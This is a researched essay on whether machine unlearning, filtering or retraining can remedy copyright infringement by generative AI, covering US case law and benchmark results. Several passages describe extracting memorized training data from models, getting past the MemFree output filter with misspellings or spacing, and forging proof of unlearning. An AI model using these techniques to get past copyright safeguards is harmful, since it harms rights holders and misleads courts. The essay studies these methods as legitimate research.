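# Whether machine unlearning can remedy copyright infringement by generative models

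## Where a generative model may copy, and what unlearning means

Generative AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion, learn from large collections of text and pictures. Much of that material is under copyright, and a model can sometimes reproduce part of it almost exactly. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft over this in December 2023. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) reprints one comparison from the complaint, in which output from OpenAI's GPT-4 follows a Times investigation of New York's taxi industry for several paragraphs, with a few phrases changed and one paragraph missing. If a court finds that a model has unlawfully reproduced a protected work, can it order the developer to make the model unlearn that work?

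Machine unlearning research tries to make such forgetting possible. The field developed around privacy. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data, and researchers wondered how a developer could honour one person's request without scrapping a model built from the data of thousands of others. Copyright raises the same worry about proportion, because US courts can order the destruction of infringing articles. Unlearning looks like a milder way to achieve the same end.

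Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) set out the reasons for doubting that it is in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Most of the paper's 37 authors are machine-learning researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research and various universities, but they also include the well-known American copyright scholars Pamela Samuelson of Berkeley, Mark Lemley of Stanford and Grimmelmann of Cornell. The first version appeared in December 2024. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, published a revised version in its 2025 position-paper track (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025). An extended text of the revision lists Miranda Bogen first.

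### Three places to look for a copy

A developer gathers a training dataset, often by scraping the web, and stores copies of the works in it. Training then turns the dataset into weights, the numbers inside a model that determine its outputs. When a user types a prompt, the trained model produces an output. Bogen and colleagues note that copying may occur at each step, and that not all of it infringes.

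The dataset and the output are easy to inspect for someone with access to them, since a book in a training dataset is a file on a disk and a page of output can be compared with the original. The weights are harder to inspect. Nobody can read a novel in them, yet a model that returns long passages of the novel must hold the information somewhere. Whether that makes the weights themselves a "copy" in the legal sense is contested, and Bogen and colleagues expressly leave the question aside.

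A remedy for one of these copies may do nothing about the others, so it matters which copy the plaintiff objects to. For example, deleting the dataset doesn't change a model already trained on it, and blocking an output changes neither the dataset nor the weights.

### Expression, similarity and fair use

Copyright protects original expression but not ideas or facts. A model may tell its users that leaders of New York's taxi industry artificially inflated the price of taxi medallions, since that is a fact, but copyright protects the sentences in which the Times reported it. A copyright owner has the exclusive right to reproduce the work and to prepare derivative works, and a plaintiff does not need to show a word-for-word copy. The US test is substantial similarity, meaning that one work takes enough protected expression from another to infringe.

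Judges apply that test from the viewpoint of an ordinary observer, and no one has set a numerical threshold for it. Cooper and Grimmelmann give two cases that no rule based on length could explain. In 1982 a federal court in Texas held that the phrase "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug was enough to infringe the copyright in the film. Ten years earlier the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had held that a longer phrase, "most personal sort of deodorant", was not copyrightable. In the recent litigation over Westlaw, a legal research service, the trial judge compared the texts personally, without experts. The judge wrote, "I am myself an ordinary user of Westlaw headnotes", in a passage quoted by the law firm FKKS.

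Even substantial copying may be lawful if it is fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Section 107 of the copyright statute gives courts four factors to weigh:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. the amount and importance of the part taken;
4. the effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

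Under the first factor, courts ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning roughly that it has a new purpose or character and does not simply stand in for the original. Courts judge each use of a work separately. In its 2023 *Warhol* decision, the Supreme Court found that putting an Andy Warhol print on a magazine cover was not transformative, but allowed that other uses of the same print might be. Cooper and Grimmelmann infer that the same AI output could be fair use if it came from a free non-profit service but not if it came from a paid one.

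So a court can rule differently on the dataset and the output in a single lawsuit. Bogen and colleagues write that in the closest earlier cases, courts treated intermediate copies as fair use when they were made to generate something new. They expect courts to be less forgiving of an output that is substantially similar to the original, unless it parodies or comments on the original.

### What US courts have held about training

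In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train its Claude models. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal trial court for northern California ruled that the training was "exceedingly transformative" and fair, and that scanning print books the company had bought was also fair, but that keeping pirated books in a permanent central library was not. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) also quotes a remark that bears on the model's weights: if training reasonably required copies "within the LLM [large language model] or otherwise", those copies served a transformative use too.

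In the same week Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over the Llama models. Chhabria also found the training highly transformative, and reasoned that the plaintiffs therefore had to win decisively on market harm. The record contained no evidence of such harm, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). The victory is narrow, since another plaintiff could bring that evidence. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* describes both decisions as confined to their facts, and adds that the US Copyright Office, in a May 2025 report, also thought that some training may be fair use and some may not.

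The first appellate ruling on AI training, however, went against the developer. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos and took many of the questions in them from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law written by Westlaw's editors. The trial court found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court in Philadelphia, affirmed. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were original enough for protection, and that Ross's use was not fair because it wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

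*Ross* is hard to compare with the two California rulings because Ross's system was not generative. It answered a question by returning passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns. No headnote reached a customer, so all the infringing copying was on the training side, and no control on outputs would have cured it.

In November 2026, trial judges were still considering whether training a *generative* model is fair use. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the *Kadrey* plaintiffs had asked Judge Chhabria in June for permission to appeal. In Manhattan, Judge Sidney Stein had a dozen or so combined cases against OpenAI, including the Times's, and the parties had asked him to decide fair use without a trial. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, counts 56 outside briefs that Stein allowed on 6 November.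 In California, music publishers were suing Anthropic over song lyrics. At a hearing on 30 October, the judge in that case complained of getting no clear answer about which categories of output were in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

### Memorization, regurgitation and extraction

Arguing about outputs is difficult partly because lawyers and engineers have used "memorization" to mean several things. Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish three meanings. A model has *memorized* a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. *Regurgitation* happens when the model outputs such a copy, whatever the user intended. *Extraction* is regurgitation in which the user set out to get the copy.

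In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind typed the name "Ann Graham Lotz" into Stable Diffusion and got back a photograph of her from the training data, a little grainier and slightly shifted. This was extraction because they were trying to get copies of training data. If someone had typed the name wanting any portrait of Lotz and received the same picture, it would have been regurgitation but not extraction. In either case, the model had already memorized the photograph, since it could hardly have produced this one by luck out of all the possible portraits of her.

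OpenAI answered the Times by calling the newspaper's prompts misuse, but that argument addresses only extraction, not what the model has memorized. A failed extraction also does not show that a work is absent from the model. Longer prompts and repeated attempts with the same prompt extract more, so a test with short prompts may miss a good deal. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to the Google Books database, which contains complete scans of books even though it permanently withholds one page in ten from searchers.

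None of these terms means infringement. A model that recites Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* has regurgitated it, but Cooper and Grimmelmann give the novel as an example of a work in the public domain. In the Lotz picture, the most obvious likeness is her face, but the photographer's copyright covers only choices such as lighting and framing. Conversely, when a user asked OpenAI's DALL·E 3 for Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford, an English town, it produced recognizable images of Vader in scenes that match no training image. This is not memorization by the definition above, but it may still be a problem under copyright because the character is protected.

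### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues insist on distinguishing two aims of "unlearning". *Removal* eliminates the influence of chosen training data on the weights. *Suppression* makes chosen content less likely to reach users, by altering either the model or the system around it.

In a database, a book has its own record, which an administrator can erase without disturbing the others. Training a generative model creates no such record. The training program runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this a very large number of times. Each weight is the accumulated result of adjustments from a vast number of works, and the traces of any one work are spread across the weights and mixed with those of other works. There is no known way to pick out the weights that hold a given novel and clear them.

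A developer can, however, treat the dataset as a database, deleting the novel and training a new model on what remains. Researchers call this retraining from scratch and usually judge removal against it, since data that never entered training cannot have affected the weights. Retraining a large model is often prohibitively expensive because the developer has to discard all the earlier training. It also does not guarantee anything about outputs, since the new model may still produce something close to the novel by drawing on other material.

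Suppression requires less computation, and most unlearning methods for generative models rely on it. Some train the model further to steer it away from the unwanted content. Others leave the weights alone and add an output filter, which sits outside the model and blocks or changes output that matches protected material. Bogen and colleagues remark that such methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning. They make an output less likely, but the work may remain in the weights.

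### The remedies in the statute

Title 17 of the US Code sets out the remedies for copyright infringement. Section 502 lets a court grant a temporary or final injunction on terms it considers reasonable to prevent or restrain infringement. Under Section 503, the court may impound allegedly infringing copies and the articles used to make them while a case is running. In its final judgment, it may order their "destruction or other reasonable disposition". *Deletion Is Not Infringement*, on the law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes this wording in full. Section 504 lets the owner recover either actual losses plus the infringer's profits, or statutory damages, which are ordinarily between $750 and $30,000 for each work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

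Model destruction, a court order to delete a trained model as an infringing article, would rest on section 503. The Times has asked for this remedy against OpenAI's GPT models. These sections don't mention unlearning, so a judge who wanted to order it would have to write it into an injunction or treat it as the "other reasonable disposition" that section 503 allows in place of destruction.

The *Bartz* settlement took neither course. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded and any copies of them, and certified that it had not used any part of those collections to train its commercially released models.

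## The case for unlearning or filtering, and how the methods perform

A technical remedy is attractive because it might stop a model from copying a protected work without ending the model's other uses. Suppose a court finds that a model has unlawfully reproduced a novel. Damages would compensate the novelist for past copying, but the model would stay in use and could reproduce the novel again. Destroying the model would prevent that, but it would also end all its other uses, most of which have nothing to do with the novel.

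### Why destroying the model may be out of proportion

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began ordering model destruction in 2019. Its first target was Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The commission's orders cover any model derived "in whole or in part" from unlawful data. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) calls this a "no bad bytes" rule. The rule was arguably fair to Cambridge Analytica, whose tools seem to have drawn most of their value from the unlawful data. Under the same rule, a large language model could be destroyed because of one unlawfully used work in a vast dataset.

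Wilf-Townsend illustrates the scale with Shakespeare, whose complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes). OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, of which Shakespeare would make up about 0.000009%. If training on these works were unlawful, destroying GPT-4 would cost OpenAI far more than it had gained from the infringement, because almost none of the model's ability to write code or translate would come from Shakespeare. The threat of destruction would also distort settlements, since a small claim could put a company's most valuable asset at risk.

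Because section 503 permits destruction without requiring it, courts apply the test for permanent injunctions. They consider whether the plaintiff has suffered irreparable injury, whether money is inadequate, the balance of hardships and the public interest. Wilf-Townsend compares an infringing model to a building that strays onto a neighbour's land. Courts usually let the building stand if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder did not know of the mistake. However, Wilf-Townsend accepts that destruction may be justified when nothing can stop people from using a model to generate unlawful copies. The case against destruction therefore depends partly on whether the technical alternatives work.

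*How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases* (Samuelson, 2024) lists similar reasons for a judge to refuse to order destruction: the dataset contains lawful material, the developer has invested heavily, and the public may lose a useful tool. Samuelson also doubts that large damages would be more proportionate. Statutory damages for millions of works could bankrupt most generative AI companies, though perhaps not Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft. If a developer has released a model for anyone to download, neither a destruction order nor an unlearning order would affect copies that others have already downloaded.

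Courts are supposed to grant an injunction no broader than the harm requires. Wilf-Townsend suggests that a judge could order further training, output filters or, as the methods improve, unlearning, and expects compliance to be "probabilistic rather than perfect". Another option is a compulsory licence, under which the developer pays a fee each time the model produces something close enough to the work. In *Machine Unlearning*, the US law firm Farella Braun + Martel treats unlearning as a form of restitution. Just as a trespasser must leave the land and a thief must return the goods, a developer might have to remove private data from a model. The firm adds that no legal opinion had yet included unlearning as a remedy.

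### Retraining, whole or in part

Wilf-Townsend estimates that training a leading language model, or retraining one from scratch, costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer that lost several lawsuits in succession might have to pay that amount several times.

A developer can make retraining less expensive by planning ahead. Under an approach called SISA, the developer divides the dataset into parts and saves copies of the model, known as checkpoints, trained on different parts. To remove a work, the developer retrains from a checkpoint that was not trained on it. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that this gives a verifiable guarantee of removal. But SISA cannot help with a model already trained in the ordinary way, which is the kind at issue in current lawsuits. Storing many copies of a large model is also expensive. Researchers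 have therefore mostly applied SISA to the later stage in which a developer adapts an existing model to a particular task, where it does not remove what the model memorized in its original training.

### Further training that lowers the probability of a text

Most unlearning methods start from the finished model and train it a little more. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give the general objective, which in simplified notation is:

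J(w) = a·F(w) + b·R(w) + c·P(w, w₀)

w stands for the weights during the new training and w₀ for the original weights. F is the forgetting term, which is low when the model no longer produces the disputed text. R is the model's error on text it should still handle well. P is an optional penalty for moving far from the original weights. a, b and c set the importance of each term, and training adjusts w to make J small.

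The simplest choice for F reverses ordinary training, which raises the probability a language model assigns to the token that actually comes next. *Gradient ascent* sets F to the negative of the usual error on the disputed text, so reducing F makes the correct next token less likely. But that probability can always go lower, and the updates that lower it can also damage the model's general language ability.

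Later methods limit the damage. *Negative preference optimization* makes smaller changes to the model as a passage's probability falls below what it was under the original model. RMU changes the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. It steers them towards a fixed random pattern when the text is one to forget, and holds them steady otherwise. Both methods depend on the text chosen for R, since an ability not needed for that text has little protection.

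None of this shows that the model now resembles one that never saw the work. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods judged against retraining. They point out that a model that refuses every question about a work can get a perfect score for forgetting, even though a model retrained without the work would behave quite differently. Text that a model appears to have unlearned can also return after later changes to the model, even benign ones.

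### The Harry Potter experiment

The best-known early attempt to make a model unlearn a copyrighted work is *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), which aimed to make Meta's Llama 2 behave as if it had never been trained on the Harry Potter books. Eldan and Russinovich first trained a copy of the model further on the books and compared it with the original to see which words the extra training made more likely. They then replaced names and phrases peculiar to the series with generic ones and used the model's own predictions to find an ordinary continuation at each point. Finally, they trained the original model to produce these continuations.

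The changed model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and said his two best friends were "a talking cat and a dragon". It completed the prompt "Ron and Hermione went" by saying they went to the park to play basketball.

Later tests found that the model still had the knowledge. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the model gave correct facts about the series when questioned in Russian. In examples from *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024), the model's answers contradicted each other: one was that J.K. Rowling did not write the series, and another was that the series did not exist. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) obtained similar claims of ignorance by putting guardrails around ordinary chat models. So asking a model questions about Harry Potter is not enough to tell whether it has lost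 the books or has only stopped answering questions about them.

The experiment also targeted the wrong thing for copyright purposes. A judge would have no reason to suppress the fact that Harry's best friends are Ron and Hermione. Whether the model can still recite a chapter matters more.

### How output filters work

An output filter needs an index of the works it protects. Comparing every answer with millions of documents would be slow, so several filters use a *Bloom filter*, a compact index that can be checked quickly for a short string. It never misses a string that is in the indexed works, but it occasionally flags one that isn't.

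GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, has an optional filter that checks finished suggestions. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the filter compares each suggestion and the surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub. If it finds a match or near match, it hides the suggestion from the user.

MemFree acts earlier, while the model is still writing. Before accepting a token, it checks whether that token would complete a sequence of a set length from the protected text. If so, it takes the model's next choice and checks again. The words before the blocked token remain, and the output can return to the original text. Wei and colleagues saw protected text get past MemFree with a misspelling, an extra space or a line break, changes that do not reduce the legal risk.

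*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes BloomScrub, which rewrites long quotes from copyrighted works. It checks every 25-character string in the answer against an index of those works and joins overlapping matches into longer quotes. If a quote exceeds the permitted length, a language model rewords it and the check runs again. If a long quote survives a fixed number of rounds, the system can decline to answer. This last step ensures that no quote from the indexed works longer than the limit reaches the user. The check also ignores spacing, punctuation and capitalization, so it catches some copying that MemFree misses.

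Another technique, R-CAD, adjusts the model's predictions instead of looking for matches. It retrieves a protected passage related to the prompt, works out which next tokens that passage makes likely, and lowers their probability. It fails if it retrieves the wrong passage, and it roughly halves the model's speed because the model must run twice for each token.

All four depend on someone having added the work to the index. The filters that look for matching strings also miss paraphrases, even those that keep the plot and the order of events. BloomScrub paraphrases by design, so it may turn a word-for-word copy into a close imitation that is still substantially similar.

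### The first side-by-side test

Wei and colleagues also built CoTaEval, the first benchmark to compare such methods. For one test, they simulated memorization by training a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 further on CNN articles. They then gave the model the opening of an article and compared its continuation with the real one.

Wei and colleagues used eight measures of similarity, which they present as signs of risk, not as a test for infringement. Two measures record the longest sequence of characters or words that the texts share. Five look for near-duplicates, for example by counting shared words or the edits needed to turn one text into the other. The last estimates closeness in meaning.

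They combined the measures into a *win rate*, the chance that a method does better than another randomly chosen method on a randomly chosen example and measure. A win rate of 66% does not mean that copying fell by 66%. To test usefulness, they asked the model questions about facts in the blocked articles and gave it MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

| Method | Win rate against copying (%) | Facts from blocked articles (F1 score, %) | MMLU (%) | Relative speed |
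|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.6 | 40.5 | 35.3 | 1.00 |
| Instruction not to infringe | 54.1 | 33.4 | 34.0 | 1.00 |
| MemFree | 24.8 | 36.2 | 35.3 | 0.94 |
| R-CAD | 41.7 | 40.5 | 35.3 | 0.53 |
| Unlearning: gradient ascent | 30.3 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 1.00 |
| Unlearning: gradient difference | 64.1 | 16.9 | 15.8 | 1.00 |
| Unlearning: KL minimization | 61.4 | 16.9 | 17.6 | 1.00 |
| Unlearning: preference optimization | 66.2 | 28.3 | 33.1 | 1.00 |

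Three of the four unlearning methods had the best win rates, but all four cut the model's score on factual questions by roughly 30 to 60%. Preference optimization appears to be the least harmful of those three, yet it lowered the model's score on a separate conversation test from 4.7 to 2.4. R-CAD's score on factual questions is misleadingly high because the method was mostly inactive during them. When it retrieved the relevant article, the score fell to 5.7. Instructing the model not to infringe reduced copying more than MemFree or R-CAD did, although some outputs still reproduced long passages.

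Wei and colleagues also tested a system that receives an article while answering, as a chatbot does when it searches the web. Unlearning does not help here because the text does not come from the model's weights. MemFree still works, and on a larger Llama 2 model it raised the win rate for news articles from 15.9% to 62.8%.

### Results on text since 2025

Newer filters do better. Zhang and colleagues measured the longest sequence of characters that any output shared with the true continuation of a news article. On one set of articles, it was 542 characters without protection, 291 with R-CAD, 73 with MemFree and 54 with BloomScrub. BloomScrub barely affected the answers to factual questions, which scored 47.8% with it and 47.9% without it.

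He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, avoid the need for an index altogether. They pair a powerful model with a small "safe" one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For each token, the method mixes the two models' predictions. The mixture p stays as close as possible to the powerful model, subject to a limit on how far it may stray from the safe model's predictions s:

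KL(p ‖ s) ≤ k

KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and k is the most divergence allowed for that token. These limits add up to a fixed total for the whole answer. When the powerful model starts to reproduce a memorized passage, it assigns very high probabilities to words that the safe model rates as unlikely. Following the powerful model wouldquickly use up the total, so the mixture shifts towards the safe model.

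He and colleagues tested this on 16 novels still under US copyright, using the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 as the powerful model. Their baseline was the small amount of overlap with the novels that the safe model produced by chance, and they compared methods at settings that removed at least 75% of the copying above that baseline. At these settings, 53% of the factual claims in Anchored Decoding's biographies were correct, and its fiction scored 4.02 out of 5 for fluency. TokenSwap, which also combines two models, scored 44% and 3.77, and MemFree scored 37% and 3.18. The safe model alone got 9% of its claims right. Anchored Decoding took about 1.1 times as long to run as the powerful model alone.

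Results for methods that retrain the model are more mixed. *Obliviate* (2025) reports strong suppression of memorized passages with little loss of usefulness, but its headline averages cover only ten samples. Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *CopyShield*, trained an eight-billion-weight Llama model on five public-domain novels, including *Dracula* and *Moby-Dick*. Given 200 openings, it continued 36 of them perfectly. They then compared three defences:

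- **Training the model to prefer refusals** eliminated the perfect copies and cut the share of words copied from 26.3% to 0.2%. But 58% of the model's answers to ordinary factual questions became repetitive or broken, against 8% before. With a Mistral model the same training did no such damage, but it also left more copying, at 5.5% of words.
- **Subtracting the predictions of a second model trained on the novels** kept the text fluent but only brought copying down to about 19 or 20%.
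- **Detecting a risky request from the model's activations and refusing it** cut copying to 2.9%. It also refused 16% of legitimate factual questions.

None of the three selectively prevented close paraphrase.

Good results in these tests do not show that a defence would hold for a whole book, because He et al. and Alshehyari et al. both capped outputs at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that extracted an entire Harry Potter book of more than 300 pages, almost word for word, from the same Llama model that He et al. used.

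Cooper also warns against counting very short matches. Researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before claiming to have extracted training data. Another paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books, and people planning copyright suits asked Cooper about citing it. That figure counts matches as short as five words, pools 100 attempts at each excerpt, and uses prompts containing detailed summaries of the text. Cooper considers the paper's longer matches genuine, including some of hundreds of words, but does not accept the 85–90% figure. A court checking a developer's compliance with an unlearning order would face the same problem, because counting five-word matches could make almost any remedy look like a failure.

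### Results on images

Unlearning in image models usually targets a character or a style, not a single picture. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) describes an attempt to erase Nintendo's Mario. Earlier methods relied on the character's name as a keyword, and Mario remained clearly recognizable in their sample images. Training with 20 sets of varied prompts made him unrecognizable. For two of the earlier methods, switching to varied prompts nearly halved the score for how much of Mario remained. The test used 1,000 images with prompts at five levels of complexity, plus another 1,000 prompts to check that the model could still draw ten other characters, such as Batman and Mickey Mouse.

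Papers on image unlearning have often used their own tests, which makes their results hard to compare. *eval-unlearn* (2026) offers a common benchmarking framework. The Mario result is encouraging for a company that owns a famous character, but less relevant to a photographer who objects to the memorization of one picture, because the test did not look for copies of particular training images.

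## The case that unlearning does not fit copyright law

Bogen and colleagues argue that even much better unlearning methods would fit copyright law badly. Removal works on individual training examples, such as one drawing of Spiderman. But copyright can also protect the character, and a model's ability to draw Spiderman comes from many examples, so there is no single obvious way to turn "forget Spiderman" into a list of examples to delete.

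A short list of material to delete will probably miss something. A developer could delete every in-copyright image of Spiderman it can find and still leave photographs of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes. A longer list that covered everything to do with comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form might work better against Spiderman, but the model would also lose a great deal that nobody objected to.

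### Removing a work may not stop the output

The main example is CommonCanvas, an image model. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), its developers trained it on roughly 70 million images released under Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. The images lacked suitable captions, so the developers generated them by machine. In human ratings, the largest version did about as well as Stable Diffusion 2.

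The training images include personal photographs in which Mickey Mouse appears, for example from Disney World, but no unlicensed, in-copyright pictures of him. When Bogen and colleagues typed "Mickey Mouse", the model produced a recognizable Mickey, which they think a court could find substantially similar to Disney's character. A photographer's licence covers the photographer's rights but not Disney's, so a developer can have a licence for every file and still train a model that draws a character Disney has not licensed.

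We can't tell from this one picture how much removal reduces the risk, because nobody trained a second CommonCanvas with Disney's own images added. Bogen and colleagues accept that removal may reduce it. Mickey was also in CommonCanvas's training data, so the model did not reinvent him.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models with up to 2.8 billion weights. (All seven also co-wrote the unlearning paper.) They found 50-token passages in the training data that a model completed word for word when given the first half. When they deleted every exact copy of those passages and trained a new model from scratch, it still completed about 40% of them.

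Many of these passages had near-duplicates in the remaining data, or shared shorter strings with it. Others were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them. When Liu and colleagues also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the first part of the experiment on OLMo 2, a model with one billion weights. After all exact copies of 1,000 memorized sequences were deleted, a significant share of the sequences could still be extracted.

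So a developer who deletes a newspaper article from the dataset must also look for the websites that quote it. For text, a thorough search seems mostly sufficient. But the completed halves were only 25 tokens long, or fewer than 20 words, so these experiments don't show that a model could still reproduce a whole article or chapter after its exact copies were deleted.

Methods that try to imitate retraining at lower cost have a further weakness. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, point out that two models can have nearly the same weights and behave differently. They give a toy model with two weights, a and b:

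f(x) = a·b·x

If a model's output is a·b·x for an input x, changing b by a small amount δ changes the output by a·δ·x, which can be very large when x is large. A proof that the unlearned weights are close to those of a retrained model therefore doesn't guarantee that the two models' outputs will be close. Users can also supply the text that the developer removed, for example by pasting part of a novel into the prompt.

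### Removal and suppression also reach lawful uses

If a developer removes a novel from the training data, the model becomes less useful both to someone who wants a free substitute for the book and to a critic or parodist. Bogen and colleagues write that no unlearning method can separate fair uses from uses that replace the original. Whether an output is fair may depend on what the user does with it, and the system usually has no information about that.

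Suppression has the same problem. A filter that blocks every long quotation will also block a reviewer's quotation. Different versions of one character can also have different legal status. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024) gives the example of Mickey Mouse, whose original version from *Steamboat Willie* had entered the public domain, while the familiar version with gloves had not. A filter for "Mickey Mouse" would need to distinguish the two versions.

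How much this matters depends on what the court has found unlawful. After a ruling like *Bartz* or *Kadrey*, an order to retrain without the books would forbid a use of them that the judge had just allowed, but an order aimed at the training data would not overreach like this after a ruling like *Ross*.

### Suppression has no exact test to apply

A filter needs a rule for what to block. The legal test is substantial similarity, and Bogen and colleagues say that no computable measure of similarity captures it across different works. Copying a colour scheme may be a problem with one picture and not with another. A technique that suppresses copies of one image of Mickey Mouse may not suppress copies of another, let alone copies of other Disney characters.

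Researchers have since tried to build a measure closer to the legal test. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) used the AI model GPT-5-nano to compare pairs of texts for similarity of writing style, narrative voice, character, plot, scenes and fictional world. Their system also looks for signs of parody, pastiche and quotation, which European law sometimes permits, and for stock elements that copyright doesn't protect. On 50 test pairs, about 95% of its scores were within 0.1 of the intended score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

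The consistency is good, but Scharrenberg and Sun wrote the test pairs themselves to fit their own criteria. No copyright lawyer checked the scores, which Scharrenberg and Sun present as measurements, not verdicts. The largest errors were in judging characters and pastiche, which people also find difficult.

Using a filter can conflict with the goal of removing a work altogether. To block Spiderman, a filter must be able to recognize him, and it probably learns to do so by training on pictures of him. A developer that removes Spiderman from the model may therefore put information about him back into the system through the filter. Facebook faced a similar problem when it tried to stop the spread of intimate images posted without consent. It asked people to upload the images to a Facebook tool so that it could identify and remove them elsewhere.

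I don't think the need to keep a reference copy rules out suppression as a remedy, since a copyright owner may be happy for a developer to keep one if its only use is to block infringement. But suppression cannot satisfy a plaintiff who wants the defendant to hold no trace of the work. It also does little for models whose weights anyone can download, because whoever runs the model has to add the filter.

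### Retraining as evidence about copying

Unlearning might also be useful as evidence, before a court considers any remedy. To win an infringement suit, a plaintiff has to prove copying, and a defendant who independently created a similar work does not infringe. Suppose an artist sues over a picture that a model produced. The developer could retrain the model without the artist's work and enter the same prompt. If the new model produces nearly the same picture, the artist's work seems not to have caused the first one.

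Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning "tempting but incorrect". The new dataset may still contain other people's works based on the artist's, some of which may be fair uses, so the model could have copied the artist indirectly. For example, a developer accused of copying Mickey Mouse could point out that CommonCanvas, which was trained without Disney's own pictures, also draws him, but nobody would conclude that CommonCanvas had created Mickey independently. Similarly, in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, about 40% of the passages would have looked like independent creation until the researchers removed the near-copies.

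Conversely, if the picture changes a great deal after retraining without the artist's work, the plaintiff can argue that the work may have been the cause, but the change could also come from randomness in training. Because of random elements such as the order in which the model receives the examples, two models trained on the *same* dataset can respond quite differently to the same prompt. In *Train Once, Answer All*, the share of extractable sequences varied even between checkpoints of the same model.

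A fair comparison would need several models trained with the work, several trained without it, and many outputs from each. Most plaintiffs could not afford this at the retraining costs Wilf-Townsend estimates. Someone would still have to judge whether the two sets of pictures differed in a way that matters under copyright law.

The other side may not be able to trust the experiment either. Alkhatib and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a developer can forge proof of unlearning by producing a record of training steps that appears to leave out the disputed data, although the weights are identical to those of a model that used it. An independent auditor could help but would complicate the process.

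Retraining can still be useful evidence if the developer can show that it also removed near-copies and derivative works. A similar output would then be much harder to explain as copying. But such removal is hard to show for a dataset scraped from the web.

### Tests of copying beyond exact words

The text unlearning tests described earlier mostly measured word overlap. Scharrenberg and Sun used their AI judge to look for less literal copying. They took about 500 passages by 11 Dutch authors from before 1900, as stand-ins for works still in copyright, and translated them into modern Dutch and English. They trained a small Llama model on the passages, then used negative preference optimization to make it unlearn about 130 of them.

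Before unlearning, the model's outputs scored close to 1 on every kind of similarity. After it, exact copies of the targeted passages disappeared, and average scores fell to between 0.25 and 0.35 for style and narrative voice, and to between 0.15 and 0.35 for character, plot, scenes and fictional world. The method therefore changed more than the wording, but some outputs still counted as very similar or nearly identical in one respect, most often in their characters or fictional world.

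The original model, before it was trained on the passages, gives a rough idea of how much similarity would occur without that training. In English it averaged 0.18 for style and 0.21 for content on the targeted works, not far below the unlearned model. In Dutch it averaged 0.08 and 0.04, so more seems to have remained after unlearning. The comparison is loose because the original model received more general prompts. Scharrenberg and Sun also write that the unlearned models failed a formal test of equivalence with the original, but the figures they print for that test compare the unlearned models with the model before unlearning. The few very similar outputs are better evidence of a remaining problem than the averages.

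Their study concerns EU law, and they treat style as protectable under it. US copyright does not cover an author's general style, so the scores for character and plot would matter more in a US court. They also found that the unlearned models produced less text that the judge classed as quotation, which can be lawful in the EU. Unlearning may therefore remove a defence as well as the copying.

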